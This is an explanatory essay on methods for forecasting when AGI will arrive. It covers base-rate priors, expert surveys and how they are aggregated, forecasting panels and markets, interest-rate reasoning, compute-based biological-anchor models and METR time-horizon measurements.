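A "first trial" at building AGI is not clearly defined, which is partly why a commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the framework useless. But p can be estimated without imagining a first trial. Davidson mostly works backwards from the chance of success over 50 or 100 years, which history can at least inform.

The assumption of a constant chance is harder to defend. AGI could not have arrived in 1957, because too much had to be invented first. Davidson tested the assumption by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of success within 100 years at 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. The increase is modest because the model has no information about how many of the achievements are already complete, so only one might remain.

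The method's greatest weakness is that it ignores what remains to be done. If three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years of work on each, even Laplace's generous rule would give only a 0.8% chance of completing all three by 2036. If only one were missing and it was nearly finished, the chance would be far higher. The method gives the same estimate in both cases. It is almost as insensitive to how AGI is defined, because its reference classes are too loose to separate one version of AGI from a slightly harder one.

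In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term figures too high, because the best AI systems were plainly far from AGI. Davidson calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Much of that drop reflects the shorter time remaining. But over the same five years, the dates experts forecast for AGI moved much closer, largely in response to the kind of progress this method leaves out.

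Epoch AI compared Davidson's model with one based on the historical frequency of jumps to a new mode of economic production, such as industry. Davidson's model gave an 11% probability of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2100, while the other gave 8% and 21%. Their agreement is weak support for these estimates because both models leave out how capable AI has become. A better check, which Davidson proposed but did not run, would be to apply the method to technologies that people in 1920 expected to transform the century and count how many arrived on time.

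### What the method can still do

Davidson did not intend the result as a final forecast, and says the method is of little use when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. For example, people don't need a base rate to predict when a phone will be released if its maker has announced the date. AI is an intermediate case, because researchers can measure a great deal of progress but disagree about how much remains.

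In that case, a base rate is most useful for checking how strong the other evidence must be. A 2.6% chance over ten years is odds of 1 to 37. To reach even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is 37 times as probable if AGI will arrive in that decade as if it will not. Five or six independent observations, each twice as probable if AGI will arrive, would be enough. Progress in AI can plausibly provide them, but a dozen benchmark scores that rose for the same reason are closer to one observation than to twelve. Someone who starts from Laplace's 12% needs a factor of only about seven, so the choice of p still matters after the direct evidence is considered.

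The base rate also keeps some probability on late dates. Epoch AI suggests that the long tails of these models correspond to futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. A forecaster might give those futures a 10% chance and apply the worked example to them. The example puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 17%, so this part of the forecast alone would put about 8% (83% of 10%) on AGI arriving after 2100. It would hardly affect the forecast for the next few years, where measurements of current AI deserve most of the weight.

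## Asking researchers, forecasters and markets

A forecaster can account for current AI in an estimate by asking people who follow it closely. Each person gives a few numbers, which someone then combines into one distribution. The result depends on who answers, how the question is worded and, more than most readers realise, how the numbers are combined.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

The longest-running series of this kind comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The surveys received answers from 352 AI researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The questions have barely changed, so the answers can be compared over time.

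In 2023, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found 18,459 working email addresses. In a pilot, people replied much more often when offered $50, so everyone got the offer. Fifteen percent took part.

A 15% response rate is normal for a survey this large, but it could bias the results. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace answers this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people left when they saw what the survey was about. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human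 machines.

Grace found some bias, but part of it would make the published dates too late. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. The most convincing check in the FAQ excludes everyone who had thought about the subject more than a little. Excluding them doesn't change the median answer on the risk of human extinction, but this is only weak evidence on whether enthusiasts made the published dates earlier.

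### From three answers to one curve

Nobody in the survey drew a probability curve. Each respondent gave three points on one, in one of two formats that the researchers assigned at random:

- With fixed probabilities, respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.
- With fixed years, they gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are right-skewed, with a density proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/s), where t is the number of years from now, k sets the shape and s sets the scale. A computer searches for the k and s that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the distribution's cumulative probabilities and the three stated ones.

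A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that the fit was extremely poor in more than 15% of cases, often because the curve passed through two of the points and missed the third. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years (odds of 9 to 1), but the fitted curve gave it 99.98% (about 5,000 to 1). Yet when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed.

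The way of combining the curves matters far more. Grace and colleagues take the average of everyone's probabilities at each date:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

Averaging the years instead would not work, because some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years. A few such answers raised the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI to 457,000 years, although the median was 50 years.

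Adamczewski prefers the median probability at each date to the mean. If five researchers give chances of 0%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 98% for an early year, the mean is 33% and the median is 5%. If they give 10%, 90%, 97%, 99% and 100% for a much later year, the mean is 79% and the median is 97%. The mean curve therefore starts to rise sooner and takes longer to approach 100%, because a minority with extreme views pulls it up in early years and down in later ones. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted.

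In the 2023 survey, the mean curve for HLMI reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The mean curve for full automation of labour reaches 80% in 2843. That date reflects the respondents who think automation is extremely distant or impossible, not the view of a typical researcher.

The same arithmetic complicates comparisons with older surveys. About a decade earlier, the median respondent in the survey by Müller and Bostrom gave a 90% chance of their version of HLMI by 2075, which looks much more confident than a curve that reaches 80% in 2110. But the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question in 2023 was 50 years, or 2073. Most of the apparent difference comes from the processing. (As noted earlier, the definitions differ too.)

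Adamczewski says that the choice between mean and median has a large effect and that he has "very low" confidence that he improved on the original. A third option, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people say 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%. This method doesn't work for this survey because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result.

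He is much surer that readers should see how far researchers disagree. The narrow band around the average curve in the original graph shows only how precisely the survey measured that average. When answers about tasks and occupations are pooled, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%.

### How much the wording matters

The two formats should produce the same curve, but the even-odds date for HLMI was 17 years away when the survey fixed the probabilities and 34 years away when it fixed the years. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight, and Grace and colleagues do not know which is more accurate.

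The gap also appears in much more ordinary questions. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent given fixed years put a 50% chance on automation by 2043. Among those given fixed probabilities, about 85% put the 50% point at that year or earlier. Perhaps people take the years they are given as a hint about the range of sensible answers. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may hesitate to put nearly all of the probability in the first 10.

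Answers about different milestones can also conflict. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within ten years, but according to 80,000 Hours, the median chance of AI being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because a machine that can do every task can also do that job.

AI researchers are used to numbers, which may protect them from the worst of these effects. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included example odds of other unlikely events.

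Framing effects this large are a reason to put little trust in the date from any one survey. Changes between surveys with identical questions are better evidence, because a constant bias mostly cancels out.

### What changed between surveys

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey it was 2047, and the year for a 10% chance had moved from 2029 to 2027. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues also expanded the survey from two conferences to six venues in 2023, but researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else. Even the fixed-years format, which produces later dates, gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the two formats combined had given in 2022.

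The respondents' predictions for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was one year. If researchers had changed their forecasts only because AI progressed faster than they expected, one might expect the concrete predictions to move at least as clearly as the vague one. The 13-year shift may partly reflect a change of mood about AI in general, and a predicted wait of several decades can also shrink by more years than a wait of five years.

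AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but published the report in September 2026, when the answers were already 21 months old. The median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In the 2023 survey, the estimate for this milestone was 27 years away, or around 2050, so the expected date had not moved earlier. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in the same month that the report came out, although formal validation could take several years.

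### A panel that answers every month

Surveys that take years to publish are of limited use when AI changes this fast. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its panel, LEAP, partly to solve this problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts in computer science, economics and the technology industry.

Because many panellists return, researchers can tell whether an average moved because people changed their minds or because different people replied. In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's effect on society by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the averages rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of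 participants stayed within one point of their old answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

The same round included the AGI question discussed earlier. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognize AGI before 2100 and, if that happened, a median date of 2050. The 25% and 75% dates were 2039 and 2065.

Multiplying each probability by 0.8 allows for the 20% chance that it does not happen this century:

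| Year | Chance if AGI is recognised before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 25% in about 2042 and 50% in about 2057. It reaches 75% when the middle column reaches almost 94%, at some unknown point after 2065.

Even this is approximate, because the institute published a separate median for each question, and different experts may be in the middle on different questions. In a panel of three, one expert might give a 95% chance of AGI this century and a median date of 2035 if it comes, the second 80% and 2050, and the third 40% and 2070. The medians are 80% and 2050, as in LEAP, and both come from the second expert, whose overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057. The first expert reaches 50% earlier and the third never does, so 2057 is also the panel's median.

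The same numbers could be paired differently, so that the expert who is 95% sure of AGI expects it in 2070, the one at 80% expects it in 2035, and the one at 40% expects it in 2050. The separate medians are still 80% and 2050, but the panel's median overall date is now just after 2070. In practice, people who are more confident of AGI probably also expect it sooner, as in the first version, so 2057 is a reasonable estimate, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

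It is also unclear how much thought panelists put into each forecast. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, describes his own forecasts there as "rushed". Monthly surveys on many topics keep the results current, but they leave busy people little time for each question.

### Metaculus

On Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it whenever they like. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus's four-test AGI question gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

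The expected wait was 50 years in 2020, and most of the fall since then came before 2025. Over the following year, both dates moved two years later, from 2027 to 2029 and from about 2031 to 2033. Part of that shift reflects the passage of time, since a forecaster who always says "six years from now" will name a later date each year. The expected wait grew by only about one year.

Metaculus users have a good record of forecasting near-term political and economic events, which 80,000 Hours counts in their favour. But those questions close within months, so the forecasters find out what they got wrong. They have had no such feedback on AGI. They also choose which questions to answer, and those who answer questions about AGI seem to be unusually interested in AI.

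### Reading a timeline from interest rates

Unlike people who fill in surveys, investors lose money if they are wrong, so the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have looked to the bond market. They argue that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon.

Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now and a good reason to borrow. If many people think this way, fewer will lend and more will want to borrow, so interest rates rise. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone also has little reason to save, so the argument does not depend on whether investors think transformative AI would go well.

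Economists usually write the relationship as

r = ρ + θg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ = 1%, θ = 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Suppose instead that everyone knows growth will be 2% for five years and then, thanks to AI, 30% for the next five. Average growth over the decade is 16%, and the rate on a ten-year bond should be 17%.

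Investors are never that certain, so the price of the bond is an average over the possible futures, and a payment that arrives when everybody is rich adds little to it. If investors give the AI boom a 20% chance, the rate in this example rises only from 3% to 4.6%, and if they give it a 50% chance, the rate rises to 7.7%. A 20% chance of extinction within the decade, with ordinary growth otherwise, gives a rate of 5.2%.

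Low interest rates are good evidence that investors do not regard an imminent boom as nearly certain. They are much weaker evidence against a one-in-five chance of a boom, because that would raise rates by only one or two percentage points, which is easy to miss among other changes in interest rates. For example, the real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by more than three points between late 2021 and late 2023, mainly because the central bank was fighting inflation.

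For the same reason, a rise in interest rates would not prove that investors had come to expect transformative AI. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push rates up even if they expect only a profitable product.

Another objection is that individual savers may not expect their own consumption to grow along with total consumption. A worker who fears losing a job to AI may save more, and anyone who thinks the gains will go to owners of capital has a reason to acquire some. Money might also become more useful if AI made it possible to buy things like a much longer life. Each of these would hold interest rates down even if investors took AI seriously.

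Finally, the market may be wrong. An investor who is sure that AI is coming can bet on rising rates, but the bet may lose money for years first, and by the time of the final payoff the investor will be either dead or rich regardless of the bet. The bet can pay off sooner, but only if other investors change their minds well before AI arrives. If most investors have never thought about when AI will arrive, bond prices contain little information about it, however much money is at stake.

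### Who is asked

The groups know different things and were asked for different reasons. 80,000 Hours compares several of them by the date by which each gives a 25% chance of AGI. The table adds the LEAP experts, including the chance they give of no AGI this century.

| Group | Asked in | Event | 25% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 superforecasters | 2022 | Metaculus's four tests | about 2048 |
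| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters | 2023 | Metaculus's four tests | about 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI | about 2032 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | Metaculus's four tests | 2029 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | about 2042 |

The superforecasters and Samotsvety considered the same event and all had excellent forecasting records, but their dates are almost 20 years apart. ChatGPT launched between the two forecasts, which must explain some of the gap, since Samotsvety's dates moved much earlier after 2022. Samotsvety's members had also spent far more time on AI than the superforecasters had. One of the team's leaders was Eli Lifland, who is now at the AI Futures Project.

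AI experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same answers when LEAP asked them the same AGI question, although people often suppose that the important divide is between those who understand AI and those who know how to forecast. AI researchers have no special training in prediction, as Grace and colleagues admit, and superforecasters may miss what is happening inside the field. Both groups gave an 80% chance, with a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the experts expected this by 2030. The public's median was 2037.

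A larger gap separates both groups from people who work on AI timelines or build the most advanced systems. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Company leaders have long given early dates too. Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out that by April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

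The company leaders' predictions may be biased, because the leaders need to raise money and because people who doubted that AGI was possible were unlikely to found or join these companies. The leaders also seldom define what they are predicting. But they see new models months before anyone else, and Todd finds that their recent predictions were only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups underestimated progress.

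Specialists' forecasts are hard to interpret. Close study of AI may convince people that AGI is near, in which case their dates deserve extra weight. But people who already believe AGI is near are also more likely to work on AI. Comparing averages cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could learn more by paying people with no prior interest in AI to study it for several months and measuring how far their dates move.

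## Estimating from the computing power required

Unlike most survey answers, a forecast based on computing power comes with a calculation that others can check. The forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to train an AI that could bring about the chosen event, then projects when a developer could afford that much. A reader who disagrees with one input can change it and see how far the date moves.

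This method treats compute as the main limit on AI progress. One reason to take that assumption seriously, according to Epoch AI, is that many of the designs behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had much more compute. Compute is also easier to measure than data or ideas.

### From a requirement to a date

The quantities are so large that forecasters work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The simplest calculation is

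years to threshold = orders of magnitude missing / orders of magnitude gained per year.

Suppose the event needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander uses Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and that better algorithms make each operation three times as productive each year. Together, those rates multiply effective compute by 10.8 a year, so it would reach the threshold in about 3.9 years.

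If compute grows only 1.9-fold a year, which is half as many orders of magnitude, the wait is 5.3 years. It doesn't double, because algorithms keep improving. Epoch had earlier estimated that training compute was growing fourfold to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold, the wait is 3.5 years, or about five if compute growth is halved in the same way.

The number of missing orders of magnitude is the hard part, and an honest forecaster gives it as a distribution. Let R be the logarithm of the compute required with the methods of some base year, and E(t) the logarithm of the effective compute a developer can afford at date t. Then

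F(t) = P(R ≤ E(t)).

If E(t) is also uncertain, the forecaster can estimate this probability by simulation. The faster E(t) grows, the less uncertainty about R affects the date. If E(t) grows by one order of magnitude a year, a range of ten orders of magnitude for R gives a ten-year range of dates. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, it gives a 25-year range.

### Six guesses based on biology

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she used biology to guess how much computing power the training would require. But "training" a brain could mean several things, so she made six guesses, which she called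 anchors.

The lifetime anchor is based on the number of operations one brain performs while growing up. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second for 32 years (10⁹ seconds), the total is 10²⁴, only ten times the compute used for AlphaStar, an AI that played the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Cotra raised the estimate to a median of about 10²⁸, mainly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

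The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra estimated this at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ operations over roughly a billion years. Nearly all of it took place in animals about as complex as a nematode worm.

Three more anchors start from the brain's speed and use what researchers know about training neural networks. The formula is

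training compute = F × H × KP^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs to process what a person processes in a second. Cotra set it at 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Based on networks of the time, a model that performs that many operations would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. KP^α is the number of training examples, where K and α come from experiments. With α at about 0.8, the model needs about 10¹³ examples.

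H is the "effective horizon length", the number of seconds of experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This is about one second for predicting the next word, but might be months or years for learning a new profession. The other terms multiply to roughly 10²⁹ operations per second of horizon, and H alone can change the estimate by nine orders of magnitude. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and split its range into three anchors.

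The genome anchor keeps the assumption that the model computes as fast as the brain, but gives it only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. It assumes a horizon of years, because the effect of a genetic change on reproduction takes a generation to appear.

| Anchor | Median operations with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
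| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgement, and gave the lifetime anchor little weight because machines need far more examples than people do. She also reasoned that if something near AlphaStar's compute were enough, some company would already have made a fortune from it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ operations and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution.

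Each anchor has a wide distribution. Epoch AI counts 28 orders of magnitude from the low end of the lifetime anchor to the high end of the evolution anchor, or from 10²⁴ to 10⁵². Despite this range, the middle of the combined distribution is fairly stable. The three anchors that require the least computing power hold 35% of the weight, so the 50% mark falls about halfway through the medium-horizon anchor. Alexander notes that removing every anchor except that one would hardly change the result.

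A common complaint is that the computation done by the nervous systems of prehistoric worms cannot tell anyone when AI will arrive. The guess based on that computation barely affects the median date, but it does raise the probability of late dates. A critic can also still ask why the other guesses deserve more trust if the same procedure produced this one.

### What developers could afford

Cotra then projected three trends. The price of an operation would halve every two and a half years. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that amount would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a total reduction of 100-fold to 100,000-fold.

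In 2050, for example, 1% of US GDP would be about $500 billion and a dollar would buy roughly 4 × 10²⁰ operations, enough for a training run of 2 × 10³² operations. Better algorithms would have cut the medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to not much above 3 × 10³¹, so a medium-horizon run would be affordable. A long-horizon run would still need at least 10³⁴. Across all the anchors, the model gave a 10% chance by 2031, a 47% chance by 2050 and a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

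*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the computing power required and much less on the trends in prices, spending and algorithms. Yet these trends can move the date by decades. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* took superforecasters' predictions of these trends from a 2022 tournament and put them into Cotra's model without changing her anchors. This moved the median from 2050 to about 2090.

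### Why Cotra moved to 2040

In 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward to about 2040. The most important reason was that she now required less of the AI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, since it would soon lead to models that could do the rest.

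The lower bar also led Cotra to give more weight to short horizons. She had favoured longer ones largely because a transformative model might have to learn unfamiliar skills as quickly as people do. An AI that mostly writes code can be useful without that ability, and developers can train it on huge amounts of existing code with quick feedback. She also gave some weight to the possibility that little more than a brain-sized language model would be enough.

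A dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as many operations as she had assumed. At the growth rates in her model, a factor of ten makes a given amount of computing available about two and a half years sooner, and sooner still after spending reaches its ceiling. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale for two more years, though it might have stalled.

### What has happened to the assumptions

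Alexander checked the report against later data, using a comparison by John Crox. The spending and price trends were close. Algorithmic progress was not: Cotra had expected about 30% a year, and Epoch's estimate was 200%. Alexander puts the expected growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. (Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply even less, about 2.5-fold.)

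| Assumption in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run rises to $1 billion by 2025, then doubles every two years | Growth was close to the forecast |
| The price of compute halves every 2.5 years | The rate was about right, but compute was already nearly ten times cheaper at the start |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years | They halved it about every eight months |
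| Training runs do not get longer | They did, which added to compute growth |
| Scaling up 2020 methods will probably be enough | Scaling has kept working, with important additions since 2024 |

The error about algorithms came mostly from the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used. The study implied that the computing power needed for a given result halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a simple benchmark than on a task nobody has yet achieved. Later work suggested that savings come faster at the frontier, because matching an image-recognition system from 2012 had become an easy task with few savings left to find.

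Correcting the growth rate moves the central date about 20 years closer, without any change to the biological assumptions. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year would have passed the median of the lifetime anchor in late 2024. It would reach the short-horizon median in late 2027, the medium-horizon median in early 2031 and the long-horizon median in 2034, if growth could last that long.

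The medium- and long-horizon dates are probably too early, because researchers measured the fall in the computing power needed for training mainly on models that predict text. Nobody knows whether it has fallen at the same rate for training on tasks that last for days.

Effective compute has passed the lifetime anchor's median, but AI has not yet had an effect like the industrial revolution's, which counts against that anchor. Cotra uses "horizon" to mean how long a model waits for feedback during training. Alexander also considers the shortest horizons ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, but this treats the horizon as the length of task the trained model can do. A model that learned mostly from quick feedback and could then do tasks that take people hours would be evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

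Critics of the report were right about different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, rejected the anchors and expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach has replaced deep learning, but he was right that AI would probably arrive before the 2050s. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on a few weakly supported trends, with algorithmic progress as a secondary example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra had entered single values for those trends instead of distributions, which made the model overconfident. The model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast made in early 2026.

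Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to limit the range of reasonable dates. The method's record fits that use better than it fits pinpointing a date. Training one enormous model with known methods is a brute-force approach, and someone could always find one that needs less computing power first, so the result is more like a loose upper limit than a best guess.

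### Later models

Davidson extended the approach in 2023 by assuming that AI speeds up the research that improves it, and his median was around 2040. Crox's update gave 2030. Better growth data alone moved the date to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a guess about how much further AI has to progress. Crox judged that AI in 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and so cut the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude.

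Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, bases its estimate on measurements of language models instead of the brain. As a model gets better at predicting human text, its error approaches a floor. The gap between its error and that floor, g, measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. The judge needs to read about ln(k)/g words to reach odds of k to 1 that the model wrote them. If the model can write a whole scientific paper that the judge can't tell from a person's, it can presumably do the intellectual work that goes into one. Researchers know roughly how the gap shrinks as training compute grows, so they can estimate the compute needed to reach that point.

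Suppose the gap is 0.1 and each tenfold increase in compute shrinks it by 30%. An ideal judge would reach odds of 100 to 1 after 46 words. For the judge to need 10,000 words, the gap must become 217 times smaller, which takes 15 more orders of magnitude of compute. Human judges are less perceptive, and if they need 50 times as many words as an ideal judge, four orders of magnitude are enough. The estimate no longer depends on the anchors, but it does depend on this multiplier, which is equally uncertain.

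The Direct Approach is also best read as an upper limit on the computing power required. An AI could do valuable research without imitating human writing perfectly, and developers now reward models for correct answers as well as training them on human text.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that Epoch's GATE model, released in 2025, and Davidson's model set the compute requirement in the same way as Cotra but add the automation of AI research. GATE also replaces the fixed spending trend with a model of the whole economy, in which investment buys compute, compute automates a growing share of tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Spending therefore responds to AI's success, as it does in reality. However, GATE assumes that investors know the returns in advance, whereas real investors have to guess them.

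Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that compute-based models gave central estimates in the 2030s. They want independent researchers to challenge the core assumptions, test how much each one matters and compare the predictions with what happens, as scientists do with climate models.

### Progress that one number misses

Using effective compute requires assuming that every improvement is equivalent to some multiple of training compute. That assumption worked fairly well while developers mostly made models larger and trained them on more text.

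Even then, the conversion could move the forecast in the wrong direction. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers could get better models from the same computing power by making them smaller and training them on more data. That discovery should not delay the forecast, but putting Chinchilla's relationship between model size and data into Cotra's formula does delay it. The formula fixes the model's size by comparison with the brain, so the new relationship raises the data requirement several hundredfold.

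Since 2024, developers have also relied on inference compute, which a model uses while working on an answer. A model that reasons for longer can solve problems that would otherwise need a much larger model. But the developer pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. An AI might therefore be able to do a job years before it can do it cheaply. An estimate would describe this better if it gave both the cost of training the model and the cost of running it for each task.

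Another problem is that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success, can teach a model far less than text does with the same compute. Text gives feedback at every word, while a programming task may give only one reward after hours of work. Cotra's H was meant to capture this difference, but an overall growth rate for effective compute does not include it.

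Recent models show this mismatch. Training compute rose nearly 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used only two or three times as much as GPT-4. Someone who looked only at training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be a small improvement. A forecaster can count the new methods as algorithmic progress, but then has to assume that researchers will keep making similar discoveries at a regular pace.

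### Money, power and chips

Training compute cannot keep growing at its recent pace for long. Spending accounts for roughly 2.5-fold of the 3.6-fold annual growth. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP, about $300 billion, in 2031. Companies can't make training runs much longer either, because a rival that starts later with better chips and methods would overtake them.

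Electricity is another limit. If the largest training run needs one gigawatt in 2027 and demand grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest run in 2031 will need 39 gigawatts, or about 8% of average US electricity use. New power stations and chip factories take years to build, even for a company with unlimited money. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track the power use and construction of large data centres, which gives early warning of a slowdown.

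Suppose a threshold is six orders of magnitude away and the current spending boom lasts four more years. At a constant 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, AI would reach the threshold in 5.8 years. If spending stops growing after the boom, while hardware still improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, it takes seven years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need compute for experiments. If algorithms gain only half as many orders of magnitude a year after the boom, reaching the threshold takes almost nine years.

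The limits would not affect a threshold only three orders of magnitude away, because AI would reach it before the boom ended. They therefore make the distribution more skewed, with a high chance of arrival in each year of the boom and a lower chance in each year after it. Cotra made a similar argument in 2022, when she expected spending to become hard to increase in the 2040s or 2050s. At the growth rates since then, this could happen in the early 2030s.

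## Extrapolating measured capabilities

Forecasters who don't want to guess how much computing power an ability requires can measure what AI already does and extend the trend. They pick a measure, fit a curve to the scores of successive models, and decide what score would correspond to the event. For a measure that grows exponentially,

time to event = doubling time × log₂(score required / score today).

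The score required causes most of the trouble. Nobody has seen an Automated Coder, so nobody can look up its score.

### Timing people, then testing AI

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It uses expert estimates for tasks that lack reliable timings. The AI then attempts every task six times, a program scores the results, and reviewers look for cheating.

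AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where k sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes through 80%, at t = h / 4^(1/k).

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. If it was exactly 16 hours, k is about 0.84 and the 95% horizon is only half an hour. The length of task the model can handle would then range from half an hour to two working days, depending on the success rate required. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

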